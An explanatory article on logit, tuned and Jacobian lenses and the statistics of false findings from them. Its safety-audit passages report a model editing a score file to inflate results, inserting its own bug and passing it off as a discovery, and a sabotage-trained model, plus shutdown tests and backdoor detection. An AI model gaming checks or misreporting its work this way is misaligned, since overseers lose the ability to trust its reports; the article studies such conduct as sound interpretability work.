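# Statistical safeguards against false findings from logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

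## How a lens turns a model's activations into words

In language model research, a lens is a method that turns the numbers inside a model into a ranked list of words. Researchers use lenses to see what a model has computed partway through, before it writes anything. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and Belrose and colleagues followed with the tuned lens in 2023. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. All three lenses return a list for any input, and one prompt yields hundreds of lists, so somebody who reads enough of them will find a striking word by luck. Brain imaging researchers faced the same problem years earlier, and many of the checks used to tell a real finding from a lucky word come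 from their field.

### From text to vectors and back

A competent model continues the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris". The model receives the prompt as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. Even "blackmail" takes more than one token in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models.

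Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, for its experiments. In that model, each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small neural network, which works on each position separately. Both read the vector and add their output to it, so after ten layers the vector at each position is its starting vector plus twenty additions. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

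The last position of the champagne prompt is the word "is". Its vector starts out holding little more than the identity of that word, but by the top layer it has to yield "Paris". Whatever the model has retrieved about champagne must therefore have reached this position through attention at some layer in between. A lens is a way to examine the vector at those intermediate layers.

Two steps turn the final vector into a prediction. First the model normalises it, which means rescaling it to a standard size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual recipe:

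norm(z) = Γz / r(z)

Here r(z) is the typical size of the entries of z (their root mean square) and Γ is a set of learned multipliers, one per entry. The model then multiplies the result by its output matrix W (the unembedding matrix). W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. Since r(z) is a single positive number for the whole vector, it scales all the scores by the same factor and cannot change their order.

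### One formula, three lenses

A lens performs that last step early. It takes the residual-stream vector h from some intermediate layer, carries it into the coordinates of the final layer with a map A, and hands the result to the model's own output machinery:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(A h))

The three lenses differ only in A, the transport map.

For the logit lens, A is the identity, so h goes through unchanged and there is nothing to fit and no data to choose. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, describes the result as the token the model would produce if every remaining layer contributed nothing. The method assumes that a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the end. The architecture doesn't require this, since the layers in between can rotate and mix the information, and only the last ones have to line up with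 W. The assumption holds reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites results from Belrose and colleagues in which the logit lens fails altogether on some model families, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens replaces the identity with a trained affine map, so that A h stands for Mh + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Each layer has its own M and b. Training runs text through the model and adjusts M and b to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's probabilities at that layer and the model's final probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and increases as they become more different. Training needs no human labels because the model's final prediction is the training target.

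This makes the tuned lens very good at predicting the model's output, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a drawback. Early layers often contain enough information to predict what kind of word is coming, and a map trained only to predict the output will show that prediction. On a prompt where the model needs the intermediate step "Mars" to reach "red", their tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the layers, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

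The J-lens starts from cause and effect. Nudge one number in h slightly, let the rest of the network run, and every number in the final-layer vector moves a little. A Jacobian is the table of those responses: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th final number changes as the j-th intermediate number changes. Because attention carries information forward, a nudge at position t also moves the final vectors at later positions t′. The J-lens uses the average of all these tables:

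J = average over prompts, over positions t, and over positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to turn a given direction into a given word with how it uses that direction in that prompt. Averaging over unrelated texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. The resulting list therefore gives the words that such a vector would tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. It does not forecast what the remaining layers will do on this prompt. The product of J and h is approximate both because J is an average and because the lens applies it to the whole of h, although a Jacobian describes only small changes.

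Fitting a J-lens means estimating the matrix J from a sample of text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. *Anthropic's J-lens*, a research engineer's write-up on the forum LessWrong, explains that each sequence requires one forward pass and then one backward pass per number in the final vector, with each backward pass producing one row of J. For Gemma-3-4B-it, that is 2,560 backward passes per sequence, though programs run many at once. Once J has been estimated, reading a vector takes one matrix multiplication.

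The formula leaves out some details of how a J-lens is fitted. The published code skips the first 16 positions of every text, where the vectors have unusual statistics, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists. The text used for fitting also varies. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted their lens on 300 passages from WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, and the ready-made Gemma lens in *J-Space* was fitted on 616. A J-lens is therefore a statistical estimate, and a different sample of text would give a somewhat different matrix. The variation may not be large in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on as few as ten texts beat the other two lenses on their tests, and that more text improved it modestly.

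Those tests used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens scored when the word was among its top k entries at any layer, for a range of values of k. The J-lens came first on all six sets and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two of the sets, one of which was the two-step questions like the champagne example. Zahedi and colleagues also found an advantage for the J-lens on Gemma. When an answer was readable before the model wrote it, the J-lens showed it a layer or two earlier than the logit lens did. The advantage is real but smaller than the excitement over the J-lens might suggest, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens quite useful in practice.

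### The grid of cells

A lens can read the residual stream at any layer and token position. Each combination of layer and position is a cell, and a prompt's cells form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. If each of the ten words in the champagne prompt is one token, a 34-layer model gives 340 cells. The lens produces a separate ranking of the entire vocabulary for each cell.

A lens produces more output than anyone reads in full, so the viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built shows only the top-ranked token in each cell. Clicking opens the fuller list down a column or along a row. A user can also pin a word, and the viewer then colours the whole grid by how highly that word ranks. Scanning the top words can turn up something unexpected, while pinning is for a word the researcher already has in mind. Researchers can also score a single word against a threshold and ignore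 the rest of the vocabulary. Or they can break the activation vector down into a small set of word directions, typically no more than 25, though there are many ways to do so because there are more words than dimensions.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists from the first third of the network are mostly noise. They are informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also quotes this range. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the token the model is about to produce.

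On the champagne prompt, a researcher might see fragments and punctuation at the bottom of the last column and "Paris" at the top. Suppose the J-lens ranks "France" first halfway up. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is the intermediate step a person would use to get from champagne to Paris. This result would be consistent with the model working out the country first and then looking up its capital, but would not establish that it did.

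The champagne example is invented, but it closely follows published ones. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the middle layers. *J-Space* repeats the test with a similar prompt on an open Gemma model. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, whereas "spider" stands out in the logit lens only after layer 26. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the last column of their readout showed "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin". *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated. The J-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 14. The paper's own variant, which changes how the backward passes treat certain steps so that errors build up less, showed it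 at layer 2.

The last pair of numbers needs careful interpretation, because the layer at which a word first appears depends partly on the lens. Both lenses were applied to the same model and prompt, but "Japan" first appeared twelve layers earlier with one than with the other.

### What researchers use lenses for

Much current work studies unspoken reasoning. When Zahedi and colleagues asked a chat model to reason step by step, the correct answer to 89–92% of simple retrieval questions was already the top word somewhere in the residual stream before the model had written any reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) uses J-lens directions to trace when and why a model becomes uncertain. Petrowitsch and colleagues look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to produce in response to a secret trigger.

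Safety audits are the use with the most at stake. A model can plan something it never writes down, and an auditor who has only the text will miss it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several cases. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. J-lens lists from early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, contained "fake" and "fictional", which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had recognised the set-up. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file to make its results look better. "Manipulation" appeared over the false figures, and "realistic" appeared over the sentence in which the model settled on the edit. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the data look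 plausible.

That reading may be right, but "realistic" has many ordinary uses, and the auditors already knew that the file was false when they interpreted it. A third case includes a comparison. Anthropic's researchers gave an ordinary coding request to a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, and the word lists at the start of its response included "secretly" and "fraud". The lists from an unmodified model given the same request had no such words. The comparison gives some idea of what the lists look like when there is no sabotage to find.

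### Null hypothesis, p-value, false positive

In statistics, the null hypothesis is that the effect of interest is absent. For the champagne reading, it could be that "France" ranks as high in that cell as it would on any other prompt.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose a researcher runs 999 other prompts of the same length, none of them about France or wine, and looks up "France" in the same cell each time. On nine of them, it ranks at least as high as it did on the champagne prompt. Counting the champagne prompt itself, that makes ten in 1,000, so the p-value is 0.01.

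A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, although people often read it that way. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. A low p-value also does not explain why "France" ranked high. The word "champagne" might bring it up by association, without the model computing any step from country to capital.

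A false positive occurs when a researcher rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Researchers in many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they accept false positives in up to one in twenty of the tests where it is true. In a safety audit, a false positive could be a report of a hidden plan based on the word "secretly" appearing in a lens's output by chance.

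## What a lens reading claims and when it is false

Whether a lens reading is a false positive depends on what someone concludes from it. When "France" appears in the middle layers of the champagne prompt, the most cautious conclusion is a readout claim, that the word ranks among the top k at that cell. A content claim adds that the activation there carries information about France. A use claim adds that the model's later computation depends on this information, and so the model reaches "Paris" by way of France. Either of the first two claims can be true while the next is false, so each of the three needs its own test.

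### Three claims from one word

The null hypothesis for the readout claim is that "France" ranks outside the top k in that cell. Anyone with the same model, prompt and lens can check, and finding the word in 400th place would refute the claim. This leaves little room for error as long as the researcher states k. Gurnee and colleagues count a word as present if it reaches the top 3 in one experiment, the top 10 in another and the top 25 in a third, so "the word appeared" is incomplete without k.

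For the content claim, the null hypothesis is the one from the p-value example, that "France" ranks just as high on unrelated prompts. A researcher can run a sharper test by comparing prompts that imply France with similar prompts that imply Italy or Japan, instead of with random prompts. If "France" ranks equally high on both sets, and there are enough prompts to detect a real difference, the content claim is false even though every readout was correct.

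Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about what the content is. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests that, on the champagne prompt, the model might have a general "Frenchness" direction, which gives "France" when combined with "is a country" and "Paris" when combined with "is a capital city". The lens would then show "France" although the model never worked out the country as a separate step. Nanda thinks this unlikely for Claude because, in the layers where the step from country to capital should happen, replacing the intermediate word affected Claude's answer more than replacing the answer word. In Nanda's own replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, replacing the answer always worked better, and he suspects that pairs like France and Paris had this simple relation.

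A word can rank high in a lens's list even when the model doesn't represent the content a reader would infer from it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens lists. The researchers also built a probe, a direction in the activations that separates real Python from other code, and removed from it the part that the J-lens can read. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction moved the probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while genuine examples moved them by three to six. So the model was holding the idea of Python without representing the code as Python. A missing word doesn't refute a content claim either, because a past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

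The null hypothesis for a use claim is that the model would behave the same way without the information. Testing this requires changing the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country's J-lens direction for another's, such as France's for China's, in 42 of 48 trials the model answered questions about capitals, languages and continents as if the prompt had named the other country. Unchanged answers would have counted against the use claim.

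Whether the model uses what a lens reads also depends on the task. In another experiment, the model read 63 items that each implied a word, such as a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers removed the implied word's direction from the layers between 38% and 54% of the way through the model. The model could still name what the sentence implied almost as well as before. But when the question asked for something the sentence did *not* describe, such as a different country, the model wrongly gave the implied answer about five times as often.

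When an intervention on a lens direction fails to change the model's output, it refutes the claim that the model uses that direction for the task, but the model may still use the same information in another form. In eight prose passages, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. "Spanish" was equally readable whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or spot a foreign sentence. Replacing it with "French" changed the answers about the language and the author, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have used the passage's language to do that, but not through the direction the lens reads.

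### Reverse inference and base rates

Inferring what a model is doing from a word in a list resembles a practice that brain imaging researchers call reverse inference. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) called it an epidemic. Normally, people in an imaging experiment do a task that engages a known mental process, and researchers see which brain areas become active. In reverse inference, researchers start from an active area and conclude that the process was going on. One of Poldrack's examples is a rat study that found more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, during pup suckling than after cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

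The logic fails because other processes may activate the same area. "If the process, then the activity" doesn't imply "if the activity, then the process". Poldrack therefore treated the inference as a matter of probability and applied Bayes' rule. For a lens, let C mean that the concept is at work on a prompt and w that the word appears in the readings:

P(C | w) = P(w | C) P(C) / [P(w | C) P(C) + P(w | not C) P(not C)]

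The probability that the reading is right depends on how often the word appears when the model is using the concept, how often it appears otherwise (the false-alarm rate), and how often the model uses the concept overall (the base rate).

Suppose the concept is at work in 5% of prompts, and the word appears in 60% of those prompts and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, 50 involve the concept, and the word appears in 30 of them. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. The concept is therefore at work in 30 of the 125 prompts where the word appears, or 24%. The table shows how this percentage changes when one of the numbers changes.

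| Word appears when the concept is at work | Word appears otherwise | Base rate of the concept | Readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 60% | 1% | 5% | 76% |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 86% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.2% | 1% |

Cutting false alarms improves the reliability of a lens reading much more than catching every real case does. The base rate, meaning how often the concept is present, matters just as much, so a test that puts the concept in half its prompts can overstate reliability. A lens that is right 86% of the time when it reports the concept on such a test could be right only 24% of the time in ordinary use, where the concept is rarer.

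Poldrack calculated the same quantities for Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a patch of it was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8%). Activity there multiplies the odds that language is involved by 2.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 69%. Statisticians call this multiplier a Bayes factor, and conventionally treat a value below 3 as weak evidence and 3 to 10 as moderate. The invented word in the table's first row has a Bayes factor of 6, higher than that of Broca's area, but it is still wrong about three times out of four.

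A tiny p-value doesn't solve this problem. Yarkoni shows this in *Still not selective* with Neurosynth, a tool Yarkoni built to link the words in brain imaging abstracts with the areas each study found active. Two researchers had used it to argue that one region is selective for pain, citing large z-scores, which are p-values on another scale. But only about 3.5% of the studies mention pain, so even in the area with the strongest link, activity raises the probability that a study mentions pain to no more than 15–20%. If the base rate were 50%, the same data would give 70–90%. The z-score is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it which probability applies.

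Base rates in safety audits can be lower still. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens scores of "fictional" and "simulation" to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. In a sample of flagged and unflagged positions, a random flagged position had a higher J-lens score than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time. A score this good could plausibly achieve the 60% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate in the table. But at those rates, only about one in 80 alarms across all 94,000 positions would be correct, even if all the other tool's flags were correct.

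### Suspicious words

The false-alarm rate is especially hard to guess for emotive and suspicious words. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), an article on the ethics and law of brain data, gives the example of a brain pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Seeing the pattern in someone else is evidence of anxiety only to the extent that other mental states don't produce it.

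"Panic" in a word list raises the same difficulty. In one of the Opus 4.6 audit cases, the model had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. It failed, then decided to insert its own bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens lists at the comma where the model changed course, and Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an emotional reaction. But programmers also call a fatal operating-system error a kernel panic, so the word could appear in a session about kernel bugs without anything resembling distress. The relevant false-alarm rate is how often "panic" appears in kernel sessions where the model works honestly. A rate measured on general text would probably be far too low.

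"Fake" appeared in the same session as the model began adding the bug, and it fits there because the bug was fake. In the staged email test, though, researchers take the same word as a sign that the model has recognized that the scenario is staged. They take it as a sign that the model has noticed an attempt to manipulate it when it appears over invented search results, and as a sign of deceptive intent in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. All four interpretations may be correct, but an auditor who uses the word to detect one of these things will get false alarms from the other three.

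Single tokens add to the ambiguity because a lens cannot show the whole phrase that would make the meaning clear. The J-lens shows "blackmail" only as "black", and the reader has to supply the rest. Nanda calls "reward" fairly ambiguous as a sign of reward hacking (scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task intended). Gurnee and colleagues warn that "fictional" could appear simply because a conversation is about fiction, and they suggest using a language model to filter out such cases. That could help with obvious cases, but if the model's prompt includes the explanation the auditor expects, the filter may let through readings that fit it.

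### Readings as hints

A reading that is right 24% of the time can still be useful. An auditor with 1,000 transcripts and the rates from the first row of the table could check the 125 that show the word and find 30 of the 50 real cases. The auditor would have to check about 600 randomly chosen transcripts to find as many. Poldrack (2008) similarly expected reverse inference to be most useful as a source of hypotheses for later experiments. Nanda expects many false positives from the J-lens and values it mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

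This is a good defence of readings that researchers report as hints, such as "the word 'panic' appeared just before the model invented a bug", but not of conclusions such as "the model panicked". Ideally, researchers would also report the false-alarm rate, so that readers can tell how often such hints are right. An auditor could reasonably check every hint by hand if one in four is right, but may not have time if only one in 80 is.

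### Chance errors and systematic errors

Collecting more data fixes some of these problems but not others. Suppose a researcher tries 50 unrelated prompts and the word appears on five of them. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With 500 appearances in 5,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 9% and 11%. Chance error like this varies from sample to sample. For a simple average, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. The noise in a J-lens matrix that comes from the choice of fitting texts behaves in much the same way.

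More data does not remove systematic error, because the error is in the same direction every time. If "panic" appears because of kernel panics, another 10,000 kernel sessions will give a more precise count of the word but won't correct the auditor's misunderstanding of it. Fitting on more text will likewise make the estimate of the average Jacobian more precise, but it won't make the network linear or give "blackmail" a token of its own.

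Refitting a lens on more text can help show whether a poor result comes from too little fitting data. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that a J-lens fitted on only 30 sequences ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did. A refit on 150 sequences left the results essentially unchanged, and the J-lens still did worse at all 11 layers. Too little fitting text is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the refit cannot show whether the cause is the method, the model or the code.

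To detect a systematic error, a researcher needs a comparison that keeps the suspected cause and removes the concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue for testing findings against explicit alternatives, partly because common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. For "panic", the alternative explanation is that the word comes from the subject of the session. A researcher can test this with kernel sessions in which the model finds a real bug and reports it truthfully. If "panic" appears just as often in those sessions, it is not evidence that the model was about to deceive anyone.

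## Why one activation fits many lists of words

Several quite different lists of words may describe a single activation equally well. A researcher can use a good set of comparison prompts to find out whether "panic" comes from the subject of a session, but not which words best describe the activation. More data does not help, because the ambiguity remains even when the researcher knows every number in the vector exactly.

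One activation fits many lists of words because a lens has far more word directions than the residual stream has dimensions. A lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* shows for the J-lens, a word's rank depends only on the inner product of that direction with the activation. A vocabulary of 100,000 words therefore gives 100,000 directions, but the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B-it has only 2,560 dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set of directions overcomplete, and many different combinations of them add up to the same vector.

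### Three words in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and the vocabulary three words, each with a direction of length one: "France" = (1, 0), "capital" = (0, 1) and "Paris" = (0.6, 0.8). On the champagne prompt, the activation in some cell is h = (5, 6). Then:

h = 5 × France + 6 × capital

h = 7.5 × Paris + 0.5 × France

Both sums are exact and neither needs a negative weight. Any blend of the two, such as half of each, is also exact, so there are infinitely many exact sums. The first sum suggests that the model has represented the country and the need for a capital but has not yet combined them, while the second suggests that it already has the answer. The numbers 5 and 6 give no reason to prefer either account.

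Ranking words by inner product avoids this problem because each word gets one score. "Paris" scores 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, "capital" scores 6 and "France" scores 5. But ranking counts shared content more than once. "Capital" comes second even though 7.5 units of "Paris" already account for the vector's entire second coordinate.

Sparse decomposition approximates the vector as a weighted sum of a few words' vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that starts with the best-matching word and subtracts its contribution. It then adds the word that best matches the remainder and readjusts the weights, repeating until it has k words. Here it starts with 7.8 units of "Paris", which leaves (0.32, −0.24). It adds "France" next, because "France" points partly along this remainder and "capital" points against it. The final weights are 7.5 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "France".

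| Method | Words, with scores or weights |
|---|---|
| Ranking, top two | Paris (7.8), capital (6) |
| Decomposition, k = 1 | Paris (7.8) |
| Decomposition, k = 2, starting from the best match | Paris (7.5), France (0.5) |
| The other exact decomposition with k = 2 | capital (6), France (5) |

With k = 1, the single best answer is "Paris", which alone accounts for 99.7% of the vector's squared length. With k = 2, two pairs of words fit perfectly, so sparsity no longer determines the answer. The algorithm returns the pair with "Paris" because it started with that word.

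Rankings and decompositions differ in real models too. Gurnee and colleagues find that decomposition typically gives a less redundant set of words than ranking. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods on the same directions and also reports the lowest-scoring words. Using both methods is good practice because a word that only one of them lists is worth checking further.

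### When a short list is the only one

*Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to recovering signals from few measurements, states when sparsity guarantees a unique answer. Sums of at most s word directions are always unique exactly when no combination of up to 2s word directions cancels to zero. If two different sums of at most s words gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave such a combination. Ruling out these combinations takes at least 2s dimensions. The example above has two dimensions, so it could not guarantee a unique answer for two words. A list of 25 words needs at least 50 dimensions, and real models have thousands.

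The harder problem is that many words have similar directions, such as "France" and "French". *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on μ, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the set. A list of K words is the unique solution with the smallest total weight if

Kμ / (1 − (K − 1)μ) < 1

which is the same as μ < 1/(2K − 1). For 25 words, μ must be below about 0.02. Even two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about that size, and the largest value among billions of pairs will be several times higher. The guarantee therefore fails for any realistic vocabulary. Failing it does not prove that a particular list is ambiguous, but a researcher who thinks a list is unique has to show it some other way.

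The choice of k, the number of words used, matters for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. They use 16 words to decompose concept vectors and remove the top 10 in some experiments. They based their usual maximum of 25 on a test in which they added words until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 words, though the number varied with the context. This number doesn't measure how many ideas the activation contains. For example, when the model had read only "shark" in a list of words, the J-lens list already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

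### A tenth of the variance

Even the best short list of words leaves out most of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, their decompositions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. They also made vectors for single concepts. For each one, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best 16 words explained a median of 6–7% of the variance in these vectors.

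A word list is therefore a poor summary of a whole activation, and goodness of fit does little to show which of two lists is better. If one list explains 7% of a vector and another explains 6.5%, the first is hardly a better description.

The J-lens words account for only a small share of the variance, but they matter far more than the rest when the model names a concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then tried to replace the item with another by changing the activation. When they used only the part of the concept vectors that can be built from J-lens words, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they used the remainder, which holds over 90% of the variance, and scaled it to the same size, the new item reached the top five in 5% of trials.

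The low share also doesn't mean that words could never describe the rest. Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens", which proposes short phrases instead of single tokens, on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out the variance across directions. Still, any such share depends on the set of words or phrases available.

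### Why a trained map can skip to the answer

Changing the transport map changes every word's direction, which changes the lists of words. For example, the tuned lens gave "red" where the J-lens gave "Mars".

Suppose one number in the vector, m, is 1 when the model has identified Mars and 0 otherwise. Later layers keep m and also switch on "red" whenever m is above one half. A map trained to predict the final layer turns m into "Mars" and "red" equally, because "red" is on whenever m is 1. A Jacobian measures the effect of a small change in m. Moving m from 1 to 1.01 leaves "red" on, and moving it from 0 to 0.01 leaves it off, so the effect on "red" is zero and the J-lens turns m into "Mars" alone.

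Nanda similarly explains that regression picks up whatever the model goes on to compute from a concept, while a tiny nudge doesn't set off that computation. Real networks rarely have such clean switches, though. If "red" rises gradually with m, the Jacobian will show it too, so the J-lens can also pick up later computation, but is less likely to than regression.

Another lens from Gurnee and colleagues, the template lens, supports this explanation. It builds a word's direction from the average activation just before the model would write that word, without using Jacobians, and it also sometimes skips to the answer. The tuned lens is cruder in the first third of the network. Its matrix M barely changes the vector there, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output comes from the constant b, which is the same for every prompt.

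Trained maps and averaged Jacobians are closer relatives than the Mars example suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the best linear prediction of y, the average of the present and later final-layer vectors, from an intermediate vector h. If h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then under mild conditions the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of that prediction:

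J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

In the Mars example, m takes only the values 0 and 1. If it followed a bell curve instead, some values would fall near one half, where a small change can switch "red" on or off. Averaging over all the values of m would then give the J-lens the same slope for "red" as the regression. The two slopes differ in the example only because m is never near one half.

Yan and colleagues treat this difference as bias in the J-lens. On Qwen3-8B, they find that both the difference and the error from treating a nonlinear network as linear shrink towards the output, and they use both to explain why the lens fails in early layers. But the difference is useful to a researcher looking for intermediate steps, because it keeps "red" off the list. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian explanation because real activations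 are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. That is a fair objection to using the formula to explain the J-lens, but the formula still shows that a J-lens depends on both the network and the distribution of activations in the fitting text.

### What averaging discards

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account of what survives the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they split the strength of its effect in the averaged matrix into three factors:

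‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here, a is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ is close to 1 if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and close to 0 if it keeps reversing. The context coherence ρ_c measures the same consistency across different texts.

A direction can therefore have large effects on every prompt and still not show up in the lens's output. For example, if a direction pushes the model towards "yes" in half of all contexts and equally strongly towards "no" in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model should treat everything after it. Information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, tends to have low lag coherence, while the topic of a document has high coherence.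 A word's absence from a J-lens list is thus weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea, especially if the idea's effect depends on context.

The same argument shows that the directions a lens selects don't determine how much of the activations' variance they hold. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions. A nudge along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of a nudge along the second flips sign between contexts and between successive tokens, so only the first remains after averaging. If the activations' variance along the first direction is β times that along the second, the first holds β/(1 + β) of the total. That is 10% when β is 1/9 and 90% when β is 9, with the same lens in both cases. So the low share that Gurnee and colleagues found is compatible with the theory but isn't evidence for it, because a high share would have been compatible too.

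Position pairs also contribute less evenly to the average than its formula suggests. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. They refitted the lens for Qwen3-8B on the same 200 texts, using only the strongest 20% of pairs. Across six sets of prompts, the number of cells with the known intermediate word in the top ten rose by 18% on average. It barely changed on two-step questions like the champagne prompt, and with only the strongest 1% of pairs it fell below the original level. These counts include only correct words, so the filtered lens might also show more wrong ones.

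### Matching the model's own variables

A word direction would be easiest to interpret if it matched the direction in which the model stores the corresponding idea. Ostrow and colleagues tested when the two match by training small transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. For each variable, they estimated the encoding direction, which is the direction the residual stream moves when the variable changes.

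They then compared these with the leading directions of the J-lens matrix. When the variables differed only in how long they tended to keep their state, the J-lens directions matched them in the order the theory predicted in every training run. When the variables differed in how fast they cycled through their states, the order held in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. Context coherence gave noisier results. The predicted order held, but several J-lens directions matched other properties, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden states.

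These directions belong to the matrix as a whole, and a word's direction is generally a mixture of them. The weight of each depends on how strongly it remains after averaging and how well its effect lines up with the word's row in the output matrix. For example, the direction for "Paris" could mix one for France with one for cities. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not use sparse decomposition, so it gives no guarantee about the short lists that sparse decomposition produces.

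The best direction for reading a variable may also differ from the one the model uses to store it. Suppose a model stores "France" along (1, 0) and "capital" along (0.6, 0.8). To measure "France" without interference from "capital", you have to read along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the "capital" direction. Under Yan and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, J-lens directions are reading directions of this kind. They suit ranking, which only requires measurement. Decomposition uses them as building blocks, which is harder to justify when reading and storage directions differ.

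### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value is consistent with the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. They call a task identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error on the questions the explanation is meant to address. In the two-dimensional example, the explanation is a list of words, and the error is the part of the vector that the list doesn't account for. Two different lists have zero error, so the task is not identifiable.

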